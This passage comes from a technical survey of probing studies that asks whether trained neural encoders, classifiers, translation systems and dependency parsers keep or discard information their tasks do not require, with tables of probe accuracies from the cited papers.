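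Widening the class-trained encoder without changing its objective raised accuracy by 16.1 points on the pair and by 11.3 points on $T$. The wide encoder probably kept this extra information from its initial state rather than learning it. As the last row shows, an untrained wide encoder already makes $T$ about as readable as the class-trained one does, because a random mixture of the inputs preserves much of their information.

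It is hard to say whether class training removed any of $T$ at that width. The probes for $T$ suggest it did, since they score 34.7 on the untrained encoder and 31.3 on the class-trained one, but these probes are unreliable. On one encoder, the probe for the pair was correct 47.7% of the time, and so identified $T$ correctly at least that often, yet the probe for $T$ was correct only 27.6% of the time. A likely reason is that the encoder arranges inputs along a line by probability, which puts the strongest cases at both ends, and a simple probe cannot pick out both ends at once. The probes for the pair score higher on the class-trained encoder than on the untrained one, though some of that lead arises because $S$ can be decoded perfectly from the class-trained encoder.

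Sevetlidis's theory also implies that less of the information in a classifier counts as unnecessary. Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and where labels are uncertain, minimizing that loss requires any detail that makes one input a clearer case than another. Finding such detail with a probe therefore does not show that the classifier stores something useless. However, the theory describes the best solution, not the one training reaches, so it cannot predict which encoders will keep information the loss does not require.

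### Room for detail

A second experiment by Sevetlidis checks the effect of width on photographs from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images. Every species belongs to a genus and every genus to a family, so a network trained to name the family has no need to tell apart the species within it. He used 277 species from 40 families, with 30 training images per species. All the trained networks started from a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. They ended in a representation with either 512 dimensions or 64. Linear probes then tried to read all three levels, with these accuracies in percent:

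| Trained on | Dimensions | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | (frozen original) | 74.6 | 62.4 | 46.2 |
| Family | 512 | 78.9 | 61.8 | 42.9 |
| Family | 64 | 82.3 | 51.7 | 31.5 |
| Species | 64 | 76.9 | 66.6 | 51.5 |
| Species | 512 | 78.1 | 67.7 | 54.2 |

The wide family network was only 3.3 points less accurate on species than the network it started from. Nearly all its surplus detail therefore came from ImageNet, and training on families left it in place, much as training on direction left the colour in place. The narrow family network lost 14.7 points. The narrow species network shows that 64 dimensions are enough for species information, so the loss reflects what the narrow family network used its dimensions for.

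Some of the species accuracy comes from knowing the family. Sevetlidis removed that help by restricting the probe to the species in the true family, about seven on average. Accuracy was 49.8% for the wide family network, 36.6% for the narrow one and 62.5% for the wide species network. So even the narrow network kept some distinctions between species that were not in its labels.

### Properties that never help

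Colour, CIFAR class and species all have some bearing on the answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, describes an experiment on letter strings with a property that has no bearing on it. A network reads two strings of the letters a and b and decides whether they begin with the same letter. In one version, the researchers inserted a single c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. Knowing whether a string contains a c never helps, even in combination with other information, so this property is like the useless bit $c$ in the three-bit task.

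The recurrent network had 200 hidden units and solved the task perfectly. A probe could still tell from the network's representation of a string whether the string contained a c, with 90.3% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. When the researchers put the c in exactly the pairs where the answer was yes, the probe scored 100%. The network therefore kept much of the information about the c when the task did not need it, though less than when the c was relevant. Ravichander and colleagues also varied the hidden layer from 10 to 600 units, and found that smaller networks did the task just as well but the probe was less accurate at detecting the c in them.

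They also tried to remove the letter c by penalizing the encoder during training when a second classifier could detect it. That classifier's accuracy fell to the level of guessing or below. However, a new probe on the finished encoder still detected the c at least 94% of the time, at every penalty strength they tried. The encoder had learned to make one particular classifier fail without removing the information.

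The main experiment in the same paper uses pairs of English sentences, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. To make tense useless for the task, the researchers trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, and compared them with networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one recurrent design, probes for tense scored 82.8% on the past-only networks and 82.9% on the ordinary ones. The gaps were similarly small for other designs, and in the corresponding tests of whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

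Here too, much of that accuracy came from the word vectors the networks started with, which already contained a lot of grammatical information learned from large amounts of text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense for this design fell from 82.5% to 61.4% on the full training set, against a baseline of 50%. With random vectors, accuracy was still about the same for past-only training (63.1%) and ordinary training (63.8%).

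This comparison is a weaker test of filtering than it appears, because nobody knows how much tense matters for the ordinary version of the task. If it hardly matters, both sets of networks were trained on tasks that don't need tense, and we would expect equal scores. The letter strings are better evidence about whether networks discard information, but they lack a comparison with an untrained network.

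Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found that a model trained for a simple purpose can also learn to encode private attributes, which they call *overlearning*. They imagine an eavesdropper who sees only the output of a network's last hidden layer, as might happen when a phone computes the first layers and sends the result to a server. The eavesdropper trains a small network on examples to predict the private attribute from that output.

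| Label the network learned | Attribute | Most common answer (%) | Read from last hidden layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a face | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Gender of a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 scene types | 1.4 | 31.0 |
| Score of a review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9 | 33.1 |

Song and Shmatikov describe these attributes as uncorrelated with the labels and as neither finer nor coarser versions of them. This is doubtful for two of the four, scene type and identity. A kitchen is always indoors, so scene type determines the label. If each person in the face collection has one gender label, identity determines the label too. The paper gives the correlation between identity and gender as 0.044 on a scale where 1 means perfect correlation, but a variable that fully determines the label should score 1. Identity and scene type are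 closer to the CIFAR classes than to the letter c, because a network can use them to get its answer. Race and the author of a review are clearer examples of information that the labels do not need.

When a variable is a step towards the answer, the loss trains early layers to make it clear and later layers to combine it with other information. The variable should therefore become more readable than in an untrained network and then fade with depth, provided that training goes on long enough and the layer doesn't need to carry it further. A variable that isn't a step towards the answer, such as race, gets no such training signal. It should stay about as readable as it was with the random starting weights, unless weight decay, noise or a shortage of space removes it.

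The overlearning results cannot confirm the second half of this claim, because their baseline is guessing the most common answer, not using an untrained network. An untrained network might also preserve skin tone, which would survive many random transformations of a small colour image. One comparison suggests that training did add information about identity. The representations of a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from their random start than those of one trained on the same number of images of 50 people. The researchers take this to mean that more varied data forces a network to learn more general features. The scene network had a different advantage, because its convolutional layers had already been trained on ImageNet.

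Song and Shmatikov also tested whether the networks needed the extra information by retraining them with a penalty on information about the input and the extra attribute. For scenes, accuracy at inferring scene type fell from 31.0% to 2.3%, while accuracy on the trained task, indoor versus outdoor, fell only from 91.4% to 89.8%. For faces, accuracy at inferring identity fell from 33.7% to 10.6%, while accuracy on the trained task, gender, fell from 98.8% to 97.7%. A stronger attack, which first learned to convert the penalised representations back into ordinary ones, raised accuracy only to 3.1% for scene type and 16.4% for identity.

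They conclude that overlearning may be unavoidable for some tasks. This is plausible, since the same penalty cut main-task accuracy from 77.3% to 29.6% in a network that recognised people in photo albums. But the scene and gender networks could still perform their tasks with most of the unneeded information removed.

### Classes that shrink to a point

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the last hidden layer of classifiers trained for a very long time. Papyan and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues to lower the loss after a network classifies every training example correctly. The activations for each class gather more tightly around that class's average until the variation within the class becomes negligible, and the class averages spread out evenly. Papyan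 and colleagues named the whole pattern *neural collapse*.

*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, gives the quantities that researchers use to measure this. Let $f_{k,i}$ be the activations for example $i$ of class $k$, with $n$ examples in each of $K$ classes. Let $\mu_k$ be the average for the class and $\mu_G$ the average of all the classes. The spread within classes and the spread between them are

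$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k,i}(f_{k,i}-\mu_k)(f_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top.$$

Collapse means that $\Sigma_W$ becomes tiny compared with $\Sigma_B$. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) reports that researchers have seen this with both cross-entropy and squared-error losses.

If the collapse were complete, the last hidden layer would be minimal in the strict sense. Every image of a class would produce the same activations, so a probe could learn nothing from them beyond the class. A probe for race on a fully collapsed gender classifier could do little better than the 42.5% it would get by always guessing the most common race. The probe on Song and Shmatikov's classifier reached 62.2%, so that network, which had trained for 30 epochs, had not fully collapsed on the test images. The ResNet-18 trained to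 classify odd or even ended up much as collapse would predict, and the decoder could no longer distinguish the five classes behind each answer.

Real networks do not collapse completely. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) explains that exact collapse is the best solution in simplified mathematical models with any amount of regularisation, but that in practice the deepest features only vary less within a class than the features of intermediate layers do. Features from even a few layers earlier therefore contain more information that the labels do not need. This fits the checkerboard networks, where information about colour decreased from layer to layer. It also fits Song and Shmatikov's comparison of networks trained to classify gender with networks trained to classify race or identity, whose early layers became very similar soon after training began. Early layers apparently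 extract features that are useful for almost any task on faces.

A small ratio also doesn't mean that the extra information is lost. It means that the information is faint, and a probe may still be able to read it. Suppose that a gender classifier's activations lie near $+1$ for one gender and $-1$ for the other, and that race shifts them up or down by 0.01, with random variation of 0.001. The variance within each class is about a ten-thousandth of the variance between classes, which is small enough to count as collapse. A probe could still read race almost perfectly, because the shift is ten times the random variation.

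Another limit of the measure is that researchers usually compute it on the training images, which the network has learned to cluster over hundreds of passes. New images may scatter more widely around the class averages, and most probes in this section are applied to new images.

### When the variable never changes in training

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make the strongest claim that training discards what the task doesn't need. They study classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope pictures of colon tissue. Common methods for detecting other kinds of images, such as handwritten digits, often fail with these classifiers. Yang and colleagues propose that the network has discarded everything that marks an image as colon tissue, because all its training images share those features and they don't help to tell the classes apart.

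Their theorem states that a network trained on one domain ends with $I(x_d;z)=0$, where $z$ is the representation and $x_d$ the features that mark the domain. They call this result inevitable, but the proof assumes that training minimises the information bottleneck objective, which penalises stored information. Given that penalty, it follows almost directly that the best representation leaves out anything independent of the label. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such penalty, so the theorem does not show that ordinary classifiers behave this way.

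The claim depends on the experiments. Yang and colleagues trained classifiers on 11 single-domain datasets and tested several detectors on foreign images, including digits, textures, street scenes and chest X-rays. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images, then measured the share of foreign images it also accepted. The table gives this share in percent, so lower is better. The averages exclude one dataset of rock photographs, which the researchers treat as an outlier.

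| Network | Detector | Colon tissue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-50 | Confidence of the output | 53.0 | 38.9 |
| Trained ResNet-50 | Distance to nearest training images | 13.2 | 25.8 |
| Trained ResNet-50 | Distance to class averages (Mahalanobis) | 12.5 | 16.2 |
| Frozen DinoV2 | Distance to nearest training images | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The methods in the first three rows all use the same trained network. On colon tissue, a detector based on the network's output confidence misses more than half of the foreign images, while one based on distances between its internal features misses about one in eight. The features must therefore retain information about the domain, since they still separate colon tissue from most other images. Much of the failure comes from the output, which does not need to indicate the domain for the network to classify correctly.

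Training on the narrow task did make the domain harder to read from the features. After Yang and colleagues trained DinoV2, a general-purpose image network, further on the single-domain labels, the nearest-image detector missed 25.4% of foreign images on average, up from 0.9% before. They acknowledge that they never measured $I(x_d;z)$ itself and that a detector may fail to use information that is present. Detection is also harder than probing, because the detectors are given no examples of foreign images before the test.

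A network cannot learn to ignore a variable that stays constant in training. Suppose that $c$ is 0 in every training example of the three-bit task. The weight on $c$ is then always multiplied by zero, so the loss does not affect it and it keeps its random starting value, apart from any weight decay. Measured on the training data, the hidden layer holds no information about $c$, but only because $c$ does not vary there. If a later input has $c = 1$, this weight shifts the activations.

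On this reasoning, a variable that was constant during training should often be readable from the network when it later varies, and Song and Shmatikov found this. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and then showed them faces of four races. A probe predicted race from the last hidden layer with an accuracy of 61.95%, 61.99%, 60.85% or 60.81%, depending on the training race, compared with 62.18% when the classifier had trained on all races. Tense was likewise about as readable from the past-tense sentence encoders as from encoders that had seen every tense.

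Yang and colleagues' networks began with features from broad pretraining, so training for a narrower purpose could remove information that those features held. The face networks instead started from random weights. Training them on faces of several races did not make race noticeably easier to read than training them on one, which suggests that the gender objective neither built up the information nor removed it. Probing an untrained face network would show whether the 62% was there from the start.

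## Translation encoders and the features of the target language

Machine translation lets researchers change what information a network needs from its input without changing the input. In the experiments below, an *encoder* reads the source sentence and produces a vector for each word, and a *decoder* uses those vectors to write the translation. If researchers train several encoders on the same French sentences but with decoders for different languages, a consistent difference between the encoders' vectors should come from the target language.

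Grammatical gender suits this test because languages differ in how they mark it. French *pomme* (apple) and Italian *mela* are feminine, German *Apfel* is masculine, and the English noun has no gender. A network that translates *la pomme est petite* into Italian can use the French gender to choose *piccola* over *piccolo*, but English uses "small" for either gender. A French plural, however, usually stays plural in all three languages. If encoders keep only what the target language must express, number should be easy to read from the encoder with any of these targets, while gender should be easiest to read with an Italian target and hardest with an English one.

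Grammatical gender is still sometimes useful for translating into English. *Un verre de bière froide* is a glass of cold beer, whereas *un verre de bière froid* is a cold glass of beer, and only the gender of the adjective shows which noun it describes. Such cases are uncommon, so training on English targets rewards the encoder only slightly for keeping gender.

### An easier target, a more readable source

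Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, ran an early version of this test. They trained encoders on the same Arabic sentences from TED talks, paired with translations into English, German or Hebrew. The encoders were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They then used probes to predict each word's part of speech and its full morphological tag, which combines features such as gender, number and tense.

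The probes were most accurate on the encoder trained with English as the target language, followed by German and then Hebrew, even though Hebrew grammar resembles Arabic grammar. The differences were small. For the paper's whole-word models, accuracy on the full tags was 67.7% with an English target and 65.2% with a Hebrew one.

Belinkov and colleagues suggest that the English system may have learned its task better. It scored 24.7 on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one, while the Hebrew system scored 9.9. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) gives this explanation some support. With English as the source, the choice of target language changed probe accuracy by 1 to 2 points when the systems trained on 200,000 sentences, but by only about half a point for most targets when they trained on the full data. If the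 target's grammar caused the difference, more data would probably not shrink it.

Belinkov and colleagues also trained networks to reproduce their own input, and compared how well probes could read parts of speech (accuracy in percent):

| Source | Translating into English | Translating into Arabic | Copying the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 93.5 | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| Czech | 75.7 | 75.2 | 71.8 |

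A network that copies its input well has to preserve the identity of nearly every word, including its ending, so it retains the grammatical information. Yet probes recover that information least accurately from the copying networks. A lower probe score for one target language may likewise mean that the encoder stored the information in a form that is harder for probes to extract, not that it lost any.

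The paper's two versions report different results for the decoder. In the original, Belinkov and colleagues reported that probes on a decoder producing Arabic identified parts of speech only 43.9% of the time, and concluded that decoders learn very little about word structure. The later version gives 86.7%, close to the encoder's 89.6%, and drops that conclusion. Its appendix lists the old figures as the accuracy for predicting the tag of the *next* word, so the original analysis had apparently paired each vector with the wrong word's tag. The encoder results are the same in both versions, so the comparison of target languages still holds. But the error shows that a measurement mistake can easily make a network seem to lack information it has.

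### French gender with three target languages

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, objected that a full morphological tag combines features that the target language may affect differently, so they probed gender, number and tense separately. They translated from French into Italian, German and English, and trained one system for each target language on the same French sentences, from 1.3 million sentence pairs of European Parliament proceedings. Each encoder had three LSTM layers with 1,000 dimensions. Its vocabulary consisted of whole words, so it had no access to spelling and had to learn grammar from how words are used.

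Bisazza and Tump used linear probes to predict gender and number for nouns and adjectives, and tense (present, future, imperfect or simple past) for verbs. They took the labels from a French dictionary of word forms and left out words whose label was ambiguous. They compared the encoder's word embeddings, which are the same in every context, with its final LSTM layer, whose vectors depend on the sentence.

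Like Hewitt and Liang with their control tasks, Bisazza and Tump checked how much a probe could memorise. They assigned a meaningless feature to a random half of the vocabulary, and a linear probe on the word embeddings predicted it with 86% accuracy. To prevent memorisation, they trained each probe on one half of the vocabulary, tested it on the other, and averaged the results over five random splits. A probe can then succeed only if, say, the representations of feminine nouns share something that extends to nouns outside its training data.

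On the word embeddings, the probes did no better than always guessing the most common label for number, tense or gender. On the final LSTM layer, their average accuracy across the target languages was clearly above that baseline for all three features. It was highest for number, then tense, then gender, though the baseline was also much lower for gender.

The target language made a large difference only to how easily gender could be read from the encoder. Gender was easiest to read when the encoder was trained with Italian, harder with German, whose genders often disagree with the French ones, and hardest with English. The BLEU scores for translation quality were 39.4 for English, 32.6 for Italian and 25.4 for German. The system that translated best therefore had the least readable gender, which rules out the explanation that Belinkov and colleagues offered for Arabic.

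Italian is also more closely related to French than the other two languages are, which could have made French gender easier to read from the encoder for other reasons. Bisazza and Tump therefore made an artificial Italian in which every gender-marked word took its masculine form, and trained another system to translate into it. Its BLEU score was slightly higher (33.2), but French gender was much harder to read from its encoder. This is the strongest evidence in the study because the source sentences, the architecture and most of the target stayed the same when the need for gender was removed.

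Bisazza and Tump conclude that encoders capture morphological features only in context, and only as far as the features transfer directly to the target words. Both claims need some qualification. The probes succeeded on the meaningless feature, which shows that the embeddings identify individual words well. Since each word in the test has only one gender, the embeddings contain gender in the information-theoretic sense, but they lack a common format for it, which the LSTM layers build from context.

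The claim about transfer depends on gender alone. All three target languages express number and tense, so the experiment could not show what happens to those features when the target language doesn't express them. Bisazza and Tump also trained only one system per target and repeated only the probing, so some of the difference between targets could be chance. The gender effect is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain all of it.

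French nouns often follow an article, *le* or *la*, that reveals their gender. Both articles become "the" in English, but Italian usually keeps the distinction. The probe may therefore be detecting a trace of the article in the noun's vector, as Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis would predict. That would weaken the claim that the encoder represents gender as a grammatical category, but not the evidence for filtering, since the encoder would still be keeping a distinction only where the target language uses it.

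### What "lazy" means here

In Bisazza and Tump's title, "lazy" describes an encoder that learns a grammatical feature only if the feature helps directly with the output. This meaning is closer to storing only what the task needs than to storing information compactly, and their experiment didn't measure how many bits or dimensions the encoders used.

Bits could hardly explain the result anyway. Write $W$ for a French noun and $G$ for its gender. Because the noun determines the gender,

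$$H(W, G) = H(W) + H(G \mid W) = H(W).$$

A vector that already identifies a noun needs no extra bits to store the noun's gender. The Italian-target and English-target encoders could therefore store the same amount of information even if gender were readable only in the Italian-target one. A readable gender feature might still take up a direction in the vector that other information could use. Bisazza and Tump similarly suggest that leaving morphology out of word embeddings may free capacity for meaning, but they did not test this.

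The results also don't show that training removed gender, because the probes could not detect it in the embeddings and Bisazza and Tump did not probe an untrained encoder. The simplest explanation is that the encoder learned a detectable gender feature when the target was Italian and had little need for one when the target was English. This resembles the checkerboard networks that never passed the colour on to their last layer.

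### Phrase structure is useful for every target

Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They trained systems to translate about 11 million United Nations sentences from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, and another to reproduce the English. Each encoder was a four-layer LSTM that read from left to right.

They probed for phrase structure. In "the dog slept", for example, "dog" is a noun inside a noun phrase, which is inside a sentence. A probe with one hidden layer used the encoder's state after each word to predict the word's part of speech and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent in the syntax tree. The baseline was the most frequent label for each word, the best a probe could do given only the word.

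All five translation encoders beat the baseline on the three higher levels, and their accuracies at each level differed by less than 2%. They also did well and badly on the same kinds of phrase, with a correlation above 0.98 between the scores across labels for any two target languages. Translation quality varied far more, with BLEU scores from 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. Only the copying network failed to beat the baseline consistently.

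These findings are compatible with the results for gender. Translation requires working out which words belong together and which noun is the subject, whether the output is Arabic or Spanish. Phrase structure is therefore useful for all five targets, as number and tense were for all the targets in Bisazza and Tump's study. Gender was the only property in either study that mattered much more for some translation targets than for others, and the only one whose readability changed much. Copying a sentence word by word requires no phrase structure, and the probes found little of it in networks trained to copy.

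On this account, number should behave like gender when the target is Chinese, which usually doesn't mark number on nouns. *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation* found that a Chinese target gave slightly worse results than the other target languages. English part-of-speech tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so a loss of number could have contributed, but the overall scores cannot show whether it did.

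Equal usefulness may not be the only reason the syntax results were so similar. Chang and Rafferty also trained LSTMs of the same design directly on the phrase labels. Although this training directly rewarded learning syntax, the networks' accuracy on individual sentences still correlated strongly with that of the translation encoders (0.84). A conventional parser with explicit grammar rules had a different pattern of errors. It was 7 to 9% less accurate overall but 9% more accurate than the translation encoders on the 50 complete sentences they handled worst. Sixteen of those sentences either left out a form of "to be", as in "he pronounced the homework finished", or described a noun with a second noun phrase placed directly after it, as in "Grant, the star baker". None of the 50 sentences the encoders handled best did either, although six omitted "that" before an embedded sentence.

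The translation encoders may therefore learn similar syntax partly because the same structures are easy for left-to-right LSTMs to learn, whatever they train on. That would make Chang and Rafferty's result weaker evidence about what encoders selectively keep, and this possibility is another reason not to read the result as a refutation of the gender study.

### Several targets at once, and newer systems

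Each source feature has more potential uses in a system that translates into several languages. Bisazza and Tump trained one such system on all three of their language pairs, using a tag at the start of each French sentence to mark the target language. Average accuracy on gender was 77%, up from 68% for the separate systems, and the differences between target languages were less visible. Given the tag, the encoder could in principle have dropped gender for English output, but it filtered out less than the dedicated English system did. What the encoder keeps here seems to depend more on what the training objective requires overall than on what a particular sentence requires.

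In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) compared a Czech-to-English system with one that translated four languages into English. Probes predicted Czech morphology from the first system's representations with 78.9% accuracy and from the second's with 82.1%, although both translated into English. Part of that gain may have come from the second system's extra training data.

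All of these systems are LSTMs, whereas most translation systems now use transformers. *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder* (2024) found that in multilingual translation models, the target language became the main influence on the encoder's vectors by the fifth and sixth layers. The encoder could therefore be filtering source features by target language, but this result does not show which features become unreadable. Recent work on gender in multilingual models, such as *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026), looks for gender in the vectors for Spanish and French words but does not vary a translation target.

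Some language models process text strictly from left to right. If such a model receives the source text before the instruction that names the target language, its vectors for the source cannot depend on that language. Any filtering by target language would have to happen later, as the model writes the translation.

*Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) comes closer to the original question, though it concerns the speaker's gender rather than the gender of nouns. Among the models compared, those whose internal states made the speaker's gender easier to read also tended to translate it more accurately. But even the encoder-decoder model, which did well on both, sometimes produced the wrong gender when a probe could read the right one. The paper suggests that biases in the model's language patterns can override information from the speaker's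 voice.

The decoder thus may not use gender even when it can be read from the encoder's representations, and interventions on text translation systems also suggest this. Belinkov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bau and colleagues altered individual units associated with tense, number or gender and checked the resulting translations. They could change tense fairly well, but had less effect on number and gender.

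## What dependency parsers keep and discard

Dependency parsing means finding, for each word of a sentence, the word it attaches to (its *head*) and the kind of relation between them. In "Casey hugged Kim", "hugged" attaches to an artificial root, "Casey" attaches to "hugged" as its subject, and "Kim" attaches to "hugged" as its object. The correct output for "Robin painted Venice" is the same tree, although the two sentences have no words in common.

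A three-word sentence has only nine possible dependency trees if a single word attaches to the root. Choosing among them takes at most $\log_2 9 \approx 3.2$ bits, plus a few more for the labels, while three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can carry up to 40 bits. A translation encoder has to preserve most of what the words mean, but a parser that stored only what its task needs would discard nearly all of it.

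### How a biaffine parser scores a sentence

Several of the parsers in these experiments use the design from *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* (Dozat and Manning, 2017). A parser with this design scores every possible link between two words, such as "hugged" and "Kim" in "Casey hugged Kim", and then picks the best tree.

1. Each word $i$ gets a word vector and a vector for its part-of-speech tag, with 100 numbers each.
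2. A three-layer LSTM reads the sentence in both directions and produces a vector $r_i$ of 800 numbers for each word. This vector depends on the whole sentence. Other parsers use a transformer for this step.
3. Two small networks, each with one layer of 500 ReLU units, convert $r_i$ into two further vectors. One, $h_i^{\text{dep}}$, describes the word as something that needs a head. The other, $h_i^{\text{head}}$, describes it as a possible head for other words.
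4. The parser scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$:

$$s_{ij} = (h_j^{\text{head}})^\top U\, h_i^{\text{dep}} + (h_j^{\text{head}})^\top u,$$

where training sets the matrix $U$ and the vector $u$.

5. Two more small networks, with 100 units each, feed a similar formula that chooses the label, such as subject or object.
6. At test time, an algorithm selects the highest-scoring set of links that forms a tree.

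The term with $U$ measures how well the two words fit together. The term with $u$ measures how likely word $j$ is to have any dependents, which should be high for "hugged" and low for "the". The formula has no matching term for word $i$ alone, because such a term would add the same amount to the score of every candidate head and so could not change which one scores highest.

A softmax can turn the scores into probabilities, as in the simplified version of this parser that Pimentel and colleagues used as a probe. If the scores for "Kim" are 0 for the root, 1 for "Casey" and 4 for "hugged", the probabilities are about 2%, 5% and 94%. The training loss depends only on such probabilities, so whether $r_i$ still identifies the name "Kim" doesn't affect the loss.

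### Whether the small networks act as filters

Dozat and Manning justify the small networks as "stripping away information not relevant to the current decision". They point out that $r_i$ must help find the word's head, find its dependents, rule out all other words, choose several labels and pass information to the vectors of neighbouring words. It must therefore contain more than any single score needs, and they argue that this surplus slows the parser and makes it overfit.

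The hypothesis is plausible, but the experiments measured accuracy and speed rather than information. The table compares versions of the parser on English newspaper text. The middle columns give the percentage of words with the correct head and the percentage with both the correct head and label.

| Version | Head correct | Head and label correct | Sentences per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| With small networks | 95.75 | 94.22 | 411 |
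| Without them | 95.74 | 94.00 | 299 |
| Without them, 600 numbers in $r_i$ | 95.63 | 93.86 | 373 |

Removing the small networks made almost no difference to the choice of heads, so any surplus information in $r_i$ did little harm there. Removing them slightly lowered accuracy on labels, but it also made the label classifier much bigger. For each label, the classifier needs a 101 by 101 weight matrix with the small networks and an 801 by 801 matrix without them, about 63 times as many weights. The smaller classifier could overfit less even if its input contained just as much irrelevant information.

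The small networks are not very narrow either. The two that help choose heads have 500 units each, which leaves ample room for irrelevant detail. Probing for the same property in $r_i$ and in the small networks' output would test the claim directly.

Researchers designed most of the experiments below to find out what parsers learn about grammar, and none to test laziness or targetedness. The results are relevant to both but do not settle either. The probing studies also do not compare trained parsers with untrained ones.

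### Deciding what parsing does not need

"They ate pizza with forks" and "They ate pizza with olives" have the same sequence of parts of speech but different trees. The forks go with the eating and the olives with the pizza. If the two sentences are equally common, the parts of speech leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the tree, and the last noun removes it:

$$I(\text{tree}; \text{noun} \mid \text{tags}) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

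Parsing therefore requires only coarse information about word meaning. A parser has to distinguish cutlery from toppings, but it can treat forks and spoons alike.

*Jabberwocky Parsing* (Kasai and Frank) notes that people easily parse Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", although many of its words are invented, but that neural parsers gain substantially from information about words. *The Impact of Word Embeddings on Neural Dependency Parsing* (Adelmann, Menzel and Zinsmeister, 2021) also says that neural parsers rely heavily on word vectors. A parser that keeps some word meaning may therefore just be using information that helps it parse.

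Redundant inputs make it harder to tell what a parser needs. When Dozat and Manning removed part-of-speech tags from their parser's input, it chose the correct head for 95.77% of words, against 95.75% with tags. The tags made little difference because the words largely reveal them. A parser that received no words would presumably need the tags badly. Removing one source at a time can therefore make both look unnecessary, even when the parser needs at least one of them.

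A variable is strictly irrelevant to a task if it never helps, whatever else is known. Few grammatical properties could meet this definition. The identity of a personal name probably comes close, since replacing "Kim" with "Casey" rarely changes the parse tree. But researchers have mostly probed parsers for properties such as case, gender and agreement, all of which can help a parser decide which words to attach to each other. For these properties, it is more practical to measure how much each one improves parsing when the parser already has its other inputs.

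### Case survives while gender fades

Vania, Grivas and Lopez (2018) came closest to testing whether parsers keep only what parsing needs, in *What do character-level models learn about morphology?* They trained parsers on twelve languages. Some built each word's vector from its characters. Others, called oracles, received the word's dictionary form and its annotated grammatical features, such as case, gender and number.

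Case marks a noun's role in the sentence. In Russian, *pis'mo* ("letter") has the same form whether it is the subject or the object, but annotators mark it nominative when it is the subject and accusative when it is the object. Case is therefore a strong clue to the label a parser has to predict.

Vania and colleagues probed each parser's embeddings, which are the word vectors before the parser has processed the rest of the sentence, and its encodings, which are the vectors after a two-layer LSTM has processed the sentence in both directions. The baseline predicts the value each word had most often in the training data. The table omits the oracles' embeddings because probes on them scored 100% on every feature shown. All figures are accuracies in percent.

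| Language | Feature | Baseline | Character embedding | Character encoding | Oracle encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Case | 71.1 | 74.4 | 86.5 | 98.6 |
| Czech | Gender | 92.9 | 98.1 | 71.2 | 58.6 |
| Czech | Number | 88.9 | 94.7 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| Russian | Case | 71.6 | 80.5 | 90.4 | 98.5 |
| Russian | Gender | 87.7 | 97.4 | 69.9 | 57.3 |
| Russian | Number | 83.7 | 94.5 | 85.7 | 83.8 |
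| German | Case | 35.2 | 35.7 | 80.8 | 99.7 |
| German | Gender | 56.8 | 63.6 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| German | Number | 59.1 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 93.9 |

The Czech oracle received case and gender in the same format and passed them through the same encoder, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points on case and 41.4 on gender. An encoder that lost all information equally should not produce such a gap. In the character-based Czech parser, gender also became harder to decode, but case became easier because the encoder added information about it from the surrounding words.

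The probe's accuracy on Czech gender was also only 58.6%, well below the 92.9% baseline from remembering each word's usual gender. A probe that could still recognise the words should have done much better. This suggests that the encoder had made the words' identity harder to read too, although Vania and colleagues did not test that separately.

The German results only partly resemble the Czech ones, although the paper describes them as similar. In the German parser that read characters, probes predicted gender and number more accurately after the encoder than before it. German nouns often look the same whatever their role, and the articles in front of them reveal more, so the encoder probably picked up these features from the context along with case. The German oracle also kept number fairly well. In Finnish, which has no grammatical gender, probes on the oracle's encodings scored only slightly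 higher for case (91.4%) than for number (89.5%).

A comparison with an untrained encoder would help to interpret these differences, since a random LSTM might happen to preserve one feature better than another. But random loss of information would not easily explain why accuracy on German case rose from 35.7% to 80.8%, so the encoder must have learned to combine clues from several words.

Vania and colleagues also measured how much case helps parsing. The table gives the percentage of words with the correct head and label on test sentences.

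| Input to the parser | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 90.6 | 84.5 | 92.4 |
| Characters and predicted case | 91.8 | 86.4 | 93.3 |
| Characters and annotated case | 91.9 | 86.9 | 93.5 |
| All annotated features (oracle) | 92.0 | 86.5 | 93.3 |

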